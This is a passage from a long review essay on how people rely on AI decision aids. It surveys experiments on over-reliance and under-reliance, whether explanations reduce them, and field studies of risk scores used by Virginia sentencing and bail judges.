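With money at stake, people without the AI lost about 3 cents on average over the six questions, and people with it lost about 36. The share of right answers also fell with the AI, so participants must have given up some answers that they would have got right alone. The second experiment also measured confidence, which the AI raised from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake.

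Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. They are judging the delegation by its outcome, but the participants didn't know that someone had picked the questions to make the AI fail. The researchers also found that stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so a person used to such models had some reason to expect a right answer. With these payments, it makes sense to answer whenever the chance of being right is above one half. The participants' mistake was their confidence in the advice, and given that confidence, answering was reasonable.

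The measure of "I don't know" is also a little broad. It includes blank answers and random typing, and some online workers may have used the AI just to fill in the box. This is unlikely to explain most of the effect, though, because the effect persisted when wrong answers cost money. Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know whether the same thing happens when the AI is usually right. If it does, it would matter a good deal in medicine, where "I don't know" often leads a doctor to order another test.

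### Is it the machine?

Testing whether people follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine requires giving other people the same advice from a human. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, where 295 participants judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance supposedly from an AI or from humans, and the guidance was right exactly half the time.

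The source of the guidance made no measurable difference to how often people agreed with it. People with AI guidance agreed with it on 48.4 of the 80 faces, and people with human guidance on 46.9. Among people with AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people had no such effect in the human-guidance group, which suggests the effect may be specific to machines.

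Overall, participants agreed with right guidance on 30.3 of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on 17.3 of 40. Pearson and colleagues take this as evidence that people used the guidance strategically, but most of the gap would be expected even if participants had ignored it. In an earlier experiment with these faces, people with no guidance were right 67% of the time, so their answers would have matched the right guidance on about 27 of 40 faces and the wrong guidance on about 13. The guidance therefore changed about four answers for the better and four for the worse, and accuracy was almost unchanged at 66%.

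After this correction, people still show a slight ability to tell right guidance from wrong. Without help, they would have misjudged about 13 of the 40 faces shown with right guidance, and the guidance corrected roughly a quarter of those mistakes. Wrong guidance spoiled only about 15% of the answers that people would have got right. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.4, close to that of the doctor in the worked example. One plausible reason is that people are less sure of themselves when they are wrong, and so follow the guidance more readily.

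### What planted error rates can show

In these experiments, the aid was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, half of the physicians' cases in the faulty arm of the Pakistani trial, half of the faces and nearly all of the film questions. Hospitals would presumably not keep an aid that was wrong this often. The mammogram results can be recalculated for a more accurate aid, assuming radiologists would react to each right or wrong suggestion as they did in the experiment.

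| Who decides | Correct ratings, 30% of suggestions wrong | Correct ratings, 5% of suggestions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists | 62% | 77% |
| Moderately experienced | 64% | 78% |
| Most experienced | 71% | 80% |
| Suggestion alone | 70% | 95% |

Even when the suggestion was right, radiologists gave a different rating about a fifth of the time. This is easy to overlook at the planted error rate, where most of their mistakes come from following wrong suggestions and their behaviour looks like over-reliance. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the same behaviour would look like under-reliance, because rejecting right suggestions would lower their accuracy by 17 to 19 points and following wrong ones by only 3 to 4.

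The assumption behind the second column is doubtful, though, because people probably check less when an aid is rarely wrong. Each wrong suggestion might therefore do more damage in a real clinic than in the experiment, even though there would be far fewer of them. The first ten mammograms complicate this further. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that their suggestions were all correct in order to establish the system's credibility. After that, the radiologists worked with a much less accurate aid.

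Experimenters also decide what kind of mistakes the aid makes. They can plant errors that are blatant or very plausible, while a real model's errors may be neither. The mix of cases may also matter. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that a list with an unusually high share of cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold without her noticing. Most laboratory sets have such a share because cancer is rare in real screening.

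Experiments that plant errors in an aid's advice give good evidence that wrong advice can cause mistakes, and they allow a fair comparison between two groups who get the same wrong advice. A hospital can't use them to estimate how many mistakes to expect or to decide whether to buy the aid. That requires an experiment in which the aid makes its own errors at its own rate.

### Aids that make their own mistakes

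In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and again two weeks later with a working AI model's estimate on screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a particular DNA test. With the model's estimate on screen, 38 of the 560 answers changed from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

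The 38 harmful changes are 7% of the 560 aided estimates, in line with the 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical research. The false alarm rate in the formula for team accuracy must be higher than 7%, because it counts only the cases where this error was possible. In most of the 560 it was not possible, because the expert had been wrong to begin with or the model was right. However, nobody repeated the task without the aid, so some of the 38 second estimates might have crossed the 25% line anyway.

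The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the aid than without it, which a count of only the right-to-wrong changes would not have shown. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, describe both kinds of failure in more detail. In their experiment, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, then saw the answer of a language model that looks up and cites medical texts, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that the model alone was right about 87.5% of the time.

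When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched in 110 of 171 cases, a hit rate of 64%. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician switched in 17 of 48 cases, a false alarm rate of 35%. These rates give a d′ of 0.74 and a c of almost zero. The physicians were better at telling good advice from bad than the doctor in the worked example, and had no general reluctance to accept advice. In 15 of the 17 switches to a wrong answer, the physician thought a cited source supported the model's answer.

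In this experiment, physicians lost 61 correct answers by not following right advice and 17 by following wrong advice, although the paper's title stresses false reliance.

### Ignoring right advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied radiologists who estimated the probability of findings on chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

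Because the radiologists gave probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues could compare how much the radiologists' estimates changed with how much they should have changed. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated it as independent of what they had already seen on the X-ray, the double-counting problem described earlier. The AI helped when its prediction was confident and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist using the AI.

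This is much easier to reconcile with the mammogram experiment if we think of people as moving part of the way towards whatever advice they get, rather than treating over-reliance and under-reliance on AI as rival facts about radiologists. Someone who always moves halfway follows right advice too little and wrong advice too much. Rosbach and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with a weight of 0.44 on the model's estimate and 0.55 on the expert's own. The same person would therefore seem to over-rely on AI in an experiment where most of the advice is wrong, and to under-rely on it in one where the aid is excellent.

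*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without access. A physician who types a poor question may never see the answer the model gave when tested alone, so I'm wary of calling all of this under-reliance, although the trial is often cited as a case of physicians wasting good advice.

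### Who judges first

The obvious remedy for over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice, which may otherwise act as an anchor. Rosbach and colleagues describe their experts' shift towards the model's estimate as anchoring, but a sensible person would also shift towards informative advice. To separate the two explanations, an experiment has to vary whether people commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

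Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use risk scores in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. Online participants predicted the behaviour of defendants awaiting trial and of people applying for loans. Some saw the algorithm's score at once, and others made a prediction first and could then revise it. Even those who predicted first could not tell how accurate they or the algorithm were, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it was performing better.

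Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) made a similar comparison in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*. Their participants, also laypeople, predicted whether offenders would be arrested again, and their final predictions showed no sign of anchoring on the score. But they judged most cases in less than ten seconds, so it's not clear that those who made a prediction before seeing the score had formed an opinion firm enough to stick to.

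The order did matter with professionals. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and other colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In signal-detection terms, judging first raised c. This fits the *Golden Balls* experiment, where flags helped viewers less when they appeared after the video.

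With language models, it may matter less whether the AI gives its opinion first or second. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and others in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources in either order. In their fourth experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues showed people the advice automatically instead of on request, and "I don't know" answers fell by about the same amount.

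Recording an answer first also lets a court or hospital find out later whether the advice changed anything.

### Expertise, time and difficulty

Experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in both imaging experiments with planted errors. In the mammogram experiment, they gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced readers when the aid's suggestion was wrong, and slightly more often when it was right. They therefore did not distrust the aid across the board, but seem to have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Rosbach and colleagues also found that experts with more years in the field moved less towards the model's estimate, although this helps only when the estimate is bad.

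Experience is still a weak safeguard if even the most experienced radiologists are right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion is wrong. However, the wrong suggestions may have been for difficult mammograms, where experience helps less.

In the tumour-cell experiment, time pressure did not increase the number of times experts changed a right answer to a wrong one, which was 19 both with and without the ten-second limit. They did rely on the model more when hurried, moving an average of 54% of the way towards its estimate, compared with 48% without the limit. Their wrong answers were also further from the truth, by 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as time pressure making automation bias more severe. However, they present the difference descriptively, without a statistical test, and with only 19 very varied errors in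 each condition, it could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also an odd way to imitate a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients waiting.

Difficulty probably matters more, because it leaves people without a way to check the advice. Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, tested people on matching faces and predicting violent reoffending, using easy and hard cases and aids of different quality. Accurate aids could improve decisions. Inaccurate aids influenced people disproportionately on hard cases, where they had the least basis for questioning the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in medicine, too, people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify.

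Opacity could matter here by making advice harder to verify, but other things can make it harder too. A student in the cockpit experiment could check the computer against the gauges in a second, but a judge can't check a prediction about the next two years even if she knows the whole formula.

### Money, warnings and practice

Paying people to be right helped a little in the film experiments. With money at stake, participants in the third experiment asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of right answers rose from 11% to 16%. Without the AI, money made no difference to accuracy in that experiment, so people seem to have used the knowledge they already had instead of accepting the AI's answer. They still did much worse than people with no AI. The payments were tiny, and a doctor's or judge's incentives are different in kind. (Marcoccia and colleagues also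 cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance.)

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to play the part of clinicians and diagnose an invented disease by judging whether each tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI aid gave right advice on 50 of the 60 samples and wrong advice on the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light. One group read beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither.

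The uninformed students followed the wrong advice more and more as the task went on. Those who had read "20% wrong" stayed cautious, and by the second half of the aided task they made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group on the samples with wrong advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error is better than stressing the accuracy. Their data don't really establish this, because the "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from the "20% wrong" group.

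Lai and Tan found that an accuracy figure had the opposite effect, making people follow the model more. Their participants could barely beat chance at spotting fake reviews and had little else to rely on. Vicente and Matute's students could count the cells themselves, so the figure may have prompted them to look at the cells.

In two further experiments by Vicente and Matute, a general warning about errors and bias in AI made people less likely to keep making the aid's mistakes after it was removed. But in the last experiment, students who had the warning and the aid still made more errors than students who worked alone.

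The main measure in the first experiment counted only the samples on which the aid was wrong, so a warning that persuaded students to ignore the aid completely would have scored very well. Ignoring an aid that is right on 83% of cases would do more harm than good on a task harder than comparing two colours.

Letting people see the aid fail seems more promising, since it can teach them when to distrust it as well as how much. Estévez Almenzar briefly showed participants how the aid performed before they used it. This brought their trust closer to what the aid could do and reduced over-reliance on poor aids. Her participants were not experts, so someone would need to repeat the experiment with people who do the job.

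However, the introduction has to be honest about the aid's errors. Ten right suggestions in a row gave the radiologists a false impression of the suggestions that followed, and Vicente and Matute kept the aid's errors out of the first ten samples so that students would not lose trust too early. A vendor's demonstration could easily mislead users in the same way. A hospital can build a more honest demonstration from old scans whose diagnoses later tests confirmed, including scans the aid got wrong. A bail court would find this harder, because it never learns what the people it jailed would have done if released.

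## Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

People can learn from an aid's track record how often it fails, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient or defendant. Explanations are meant to help them judge the particular case. If opacity causes over-reliance, people who see a model's reasons should catch more of its errors than people who get the same advice without reasons, while still accepting correct advice. In signal-detection terms, explanations should raise d′ (the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice). An explanation that makes people accept more advice, whether correct or incorrect, only lowers c (the threshold for accepting advice), which makes over-reliance worse.

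A designer can either use an interpretable model and show users the whole calculation, or keep a black-box model and attach an explanation to each output. Rudin objects to attached explanations because they usually only approximate what the model did. If that were the main problem, showing users the real calculation should do more to reduce over-reliance.

### Showing people the whole calculation

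Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance in four experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which adds a fixed amount for each feature. Some saw the calculation, including $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only the predicted price, which was the same either way. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others.

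People who saw the two-feature calculation were better than the other groups at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them.

The more important test used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which made its estimate implausibly high. Participants who could see the calculation corrected this estimate less than those who saw a black box. The result was the same when the test was repeated with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

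Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they heard about the model, and seeing the calculation no longer made them worse at correcting the model. Relabelling the black box as a human expert also made no difference. In the fourth experiment, seeing the calculation again made people worse at correcting the model, except for those warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. That fits the distraction theory, although the warning might also have made people doubt a calculation that had seemed convincing.

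A judge who has used the same short score sheet for years is less likely to be distracted by it than someone using a pricing model they first saw ten minutes ago. Still, seeing the calculation did not make people better at correcting the model's large mistakes in any of the four experiments.

### Attaching reasons to a black box

Many earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* that the models in those studies outperformed the people using them. In one study, on predicting dangerously low blood oxygen, people alone had an AUC of 0.66, people with an explained model 0.78, and the model alone 0.81. An explanation could produce that improvement just by making people defer to the model more, as Lai and Tan's heatmap mostly seems to have done.

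Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants who had the model's help all saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

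On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. With the model's recommendation and confidence figure, they were right 89% of the time, so they achieved complementarity with a model whose workings they could not see. Adding highlighted words gave 88%, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, an argument for the model's answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong, as a lower c would.

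The confidence figure may have left explanations little to add. Bansal and colleagues divided the 50 reviews in each set at the model's median confidence, with the same result for beer and books:

| Model's confidence | Right predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 18 | 7 |
| Upper half | 24 | 1 |

Someone who looked only at the confidence figure could have known where seven of the eight errors were. This doesn't require an interpretable model or an explanation, but the confidence figures must match the model's real error rate, and the researchers had to correct theirs first.

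Even with better explanations, in which a researcher picked the highlighted phrases by hand, accuracy on the reviews did not improve significantly. Yet on the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw a version with hand-picked phrases said the AI's assistance helped, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about a new explanation feature could likewise hear that it helps, even if it does not make their judgements more accurate.

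The book reviews were an exception. When the model misjudged a review, highlighted words improved people's accuracy by 5%. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to trust the model less after seeing it make several obvious mistakes.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of whether explanations protect professionals from a faulty model. Hospital clinicians in 13 states read the cases of real patients with respiratory failure and considered an AI's diagnoses. Some diagnoses came from an ordinary model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. There were 457 clinicians, according to OR Manager's *Study* (2023), and half of them also received explanations, which marked the parts of the image that had influenced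 the model.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used the ordinary model with its explanations. The biased model made them much less accurate, and explanations did not restore their accuracy, even though they showed the model's fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

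This may be because a highlighted area shows which part of the image affected the model's output but not how. A doctor who sees colour over the ribs has to guess that the patient's age influenced the output. Even if she guesses correctly, she learns only that the output had a bad basis, and she still has to make the diagnosis herself.

### Written rationales and impressive detail

Language models can explain their recommendations in ordinary prose, which readers may find easier to follow than a heatmap. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such rationales improve oversight. In the field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals for an innovation competition. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw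 the recommendation with a written rationale. An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), reports that 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners. A conference version (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rationales influenced subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, while evaluators without AI gave the same answer as the AI 54% of the time. Recommendations without a rationale brought decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts, but adding a rationale removed this improvement. Rationales made evaluators more willing to follow a recommendation to reject, so they turned down more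 proposals that the panel thought worth keeping.

If rationales increased agreement with recommendations to reject but left total agreement about the same, they must have had little effect on agreement with recommendations to pass, or even reduced it. So the rationales apparently did not make evaluators more obedient in general, and may have worked mainly by giving them a ready-made reason to reject projects. The "errors" in this experiment are also disagreements with four people, since nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

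Convincing explanations do not always change people's decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Martens and others in which a language model turned technical explanations of an AI model's decisions into stories. Users found the stories more convincing than the technical versions in at least 90% of cases and understood the AI model's reasoning much better, but they did not agree with its decisions more often.

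Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, studied the effect of explanations that are accurate but irrelevant. They built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everybody would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. Each of the 83 participants reviewed eight candidates with the model's predictions. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and where the model came from. A second group also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the real exam results of similar candidates.

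The group given the most detail followed 89.3% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. It also agreed with the model 13 percentage points more often overall, so the extra detail increased acceptance of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts. In the group given the least detail, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups.

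This is good evidence that a screen full of true statistics can hide discrimination. But it did not test explanations that give the model's actual reason, because participants saw none. The whole model can be described in one sentence, and a participant who read it would presumably have noticed what was wrong with the model.

### Does transparency cause harmful changes of mind?

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, argue that explanations help people examine advice but also make the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the result, so people examine the advice less. The researchers asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had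 tampered with some of the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time.

Over the twelve cases, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times on average and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so they would have done better without the AI.

The researchers then used a questionnaire to measure how transparent the AI had seemed. In their statistical model, people who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes than others who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible (coefficient −0.26). But they also tended to trust the AI more and hold it more responsible, and together these two attitudes went with more harmful changes (+0.43), giving a total association of +0.17.

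However, the total for helpful changes was also +0.17, so people who found the AI transparent seem to have changed their minds more often in both directions, which is again a difference in c. The researchers also randomised only the explanations, not how transparent people found the AI. Someone who had followed the AI several times might afterwards have called it clear and competent to justify following it. The randomised comparison gives much weaker evidence, because the correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful changes was 0.105, which chance could easily produce with 200 people. Explanations might plausibly backfire in this way, but the experiment does not show that they did.

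### When an explanation makes checking easier

In some experiments, explanations do reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people compare the effort of checking advice with the effort of doing the task and with what is at stake. Their participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where tracing a route that someone else has drawn is much quicker than finding the exit. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could already check the answer easily.

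The idea can be written as a rule. Checking is worthwhile if

chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose an aid is wrong one time in ten, and each error gives a caseworker an hour of extra work. A check that always finds the error saves her six minutes on average, so if it takes ten minutes, she is better off not checking. If an explanation cuts the check to two minutes, checking becomes worthwhile. But if the two-minute check finds only one error in five, it saves little more than a minute on average and is no longer worthwhile. An explanation therefore has to shorten the check while still letting her find enough errors to justify the time.

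Most of the explanations in the failed experiments did not meet this standard. The regression showed how the model reached a price, but not what buyers would pay for a flat with three bathrooms. A highlighted "delicious" does not prove that a beer review is positive, because the word may describe something other than the beer. The participant has to read the whole review to check, which is the original task. A rationale for rejecting a proposal can leave out the proposal's main strength, even if every sentence in it is sensible.

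A chain of reasoning in mathematics is different because a reader can test each step. That may be why workers in Kong and colleagues' study could reject some of the weaker model's bad answers to exam questions. But an explanation helps only people who check it. Although citations can make claims easy to verify, they can also give readers the feeling that someone has already done so. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study who switched to a wrong answer usually thought that a cited source supported it.

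When the advice is a prediction, as in bail cases, an explanation lets a judge check only the inputs. If the explanation lists three missed hearings and the court file contains one, she can find the error in a few minutes. But if the inputs are right and the model weights them wrongly, the explanation won't help her find the error.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Another approach is to change when people see the advice, so that they have to think for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. People either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. They followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but liked the designs less. Those who generally enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

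The apartment experiments fit this result, since showing the calculation did no harm once people had priced the apartments themselves. But people may follow fewer wrong suggestions simply because they follow fewer suggestions overall, as happened when veterinary radiologists recorded their own answer first. Forcing people to think is clearly useful when the aid is poor, but when the aid is very good, it could cause more errors than it prevents.

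Bansal and colleagues tried a gentler prompt. When the model was unsure, their display highlighted evidence for the opposite answer as well as the recommended one. People agreed with the model less in those cases, as intended, but doubting the advice helps only if the person can then find the right answer, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Users' dislike of the extra step may matter more in a hospital than in an experiment. Paid participants tolerate delays in a half-hour session, but a doctor who has to write down a diagnosis before seeing every alert will soon just type a single letter. A hospital could require the step only when the model has low confidence, which is where most of the errors occurred in the reviews Bansal and colleagues used.

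### Learning a tool by using it

Some philosophers doubt that people need to see inside a system to use it well. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, compare a skilled operator to an animal handler. A good handler cannot explain how a dog's brain works, but she notices small signs that the dog is tired or confused, and she knows which tasks it does reliably. They think soldiers can get to know an opaque system in a similar way, through training and experience. However, they hold that people should avoid an opaque system unless it clearly improves matters.

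Some of the experiments support their philosophical argument. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and they outperformed the model without seeing any explanation of its recommendations. Estévez Almenzar's participants trusted the decision aids more appropriately after a short demonstration of how the aids performed.

However, both groups saw the right answers, and a dog handler sees within minutes whether her dog has found the scent. A bail judge gets no such feedback about the people she jails. If a score is too high for some group of defendants and she jails most of them, she will learn very little about the mistake from experience. A radiologist may learn the outcome months later, if at all. Without prompt feedback, people who use a system for years could become confident in their judgement of it without that judgement becoming any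 more accurate.

Another difficulty, Wood and Rebera point out, is that developers may retrain a system before anyone has had time to review the old version. Retraining would also undermine an operator's experience, because the signs she learned to watch for may no longer mean the same thing.

They also treat judgement as a limited resource and suggest that a commander turn to an opaque system when she would otherwise run out of it. Handing over some tasks early could protect her judgement for the others, but if she waits until she is overloaded, she will have little left for noticing that the system is behaving strangely. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathology experts moved further towards the model's estimate when they had only ten seconds per image.

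### Appeals and audits

Explanations can be valuable even if they never improve a user's accuracy, because the people being judged need them to challenge mistakes. A defendant told only that he is "high risk" has nothing specific to dispute, but if he learns that his score rests on three missed hearings, he can reply that two of them belong to another man with the same name. Any legal right to an explanation is of little practical use to him unless the reasons are specific enough to answer.

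The explanation must also be true. An explanation that only approximates a black-box model may attribute the score to the missed hearings when it depended on something else. The defendant could then have the record corrected and still get the same score. An interpretable model has a clear advantage for appeals because the defendant can redo the calculation with the correct number.

An auditor is better placed than a user to benefit from a model's reasons because she has time, can look at thousands of cases together, and is searching for faults instead of trying to finish a decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the strange apartments in their study by reading the regression and seeing that it put too much value on extra bathrooms. They could predict from those numbers where the model would go wrong, although seeing the same numbers did not help participants. Similarly, a clinician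 may think nothing of a highlighted rib on one scan, while an auditor who sees the same pattern in 200 elderly patients would have reason to investigate.

Audits can find some faults without any explanation. An auditor could show that the bar-exam model uses race by submitting the same candidate twice and changing only his race. But she has to think of that test. If she can inspect the model's rule, she can also find faults she did not suspect, such as valuing a bathroom at $350,000.

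## Studies of decision aids in courts, child welfare and hospitals

An auditor may find a fault in a model that its users overlook, but the harm the fault causes depends on how those users behave at work. Experiments may not predict this behaviour well, because most participants have never seen the aid before, use it only briefly and have very little to lose by trusting it.

Mistakes at work have more serious consequences than mistakes in a laboratory study, and some are more serious than others. For *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) interviewed judges in Virginia, many of whom said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A judge with this worry has a reason to follow a "detain" recommendation even if she doubts it, and to ignore a "release" recommendation even if she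 believes it. She may also know facts about the case that never reach the model. Over years of use, people form habits and may come to ignore the score or look at nothing else. A good aid also makes errors rarely and without warning. Some of these differences should increase reliance and others should reduce it, so there is no simple way to predict what will happen in a courtroom from a laboratory result.

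Field studies also measure success by later outcomes, such as new arrests, injuries or cancers, because a court or hospital often doesn't know the right answer to each case, while an experimenter does. An aid can change many decisions without changing any of these outcomes.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using two risk scores in the early 2000s. For people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet that gave points for age, sex, employment, marital status, past convictions and a few other factors. If the total was low enough, they ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover page, which meant probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence.

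This score came from a simple checklist. A judge could find the exact total by turning the pages and could check the arithmetic, but the worksheet did not give the chance of reoffending that went with each total.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the tick influenced judges by comparing defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were nearly alike except for the tick. Defendants who got it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the defendants who received it avoided the usual sentence.

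Stevenson and Doleac also compared sentences before and after the change, using defendants who were not eligible for the score to allow for other trends. Courts locked up as many of the eligible defendants as before. Low scorers got shorter sentences and high scorers got longer ones. An empty box therefore seems to have counted against a defendant, although the state had introduced the score to keep people out of prison.

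Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the score had helped judges lock up the right people. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

Part of the explanation is that judges had goals other than reducing crime. Young people are the most likely to reoffend, so they received higher risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If courts had followed every recommendation, young defendants would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points.

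Under the experiments' definition, a judge under-relies on the aid if she is lenient with a 19-year-old who has a high risk score and goes on to reoffend. But she may agree that he will probably reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence because he is young. Neither a more accurate score nor an explanation of the score would change her mind. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies, including the New York bail simulation, may have mistaken some such choices for prediction errors.

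They also considered whether prison had made the high scorers more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled out any benefit, but found no evidence of this. Weak prediction is a more plausible contributor, since even under ideal conditions their models explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

The second Virginia score, for sex offenders, could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet sentences fell overall after the courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the score gave judges political cover, because a judge who had been lenient with a man not marked as high-risk could point to the worksheet if the man reoffended.

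Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She argues that this is consistent with recommendations making mistakes have less serious consequences for judges, as well as informing them about risk. If so, judges may follow a recommendation without believing it, and teaching them how accurate it is would not necessarily change how they use it.

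### Bail judges who override the score

Virginia's judges could weigh many aims, so it is hard to say when they were wrong to depart from the score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where bail judges could by law consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime before trial.

The city's score was also a checklist, which added up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions, then converted the totals into two scores from 1 to 6. Judges saw the scores, a recommendation and all the facts behind them, and had training in how the points worked. The checklist predicted misconduct almost as well as the kind of complex model used in the New York simulation, so the city lost little accuracy by using a score that anyone could follow.

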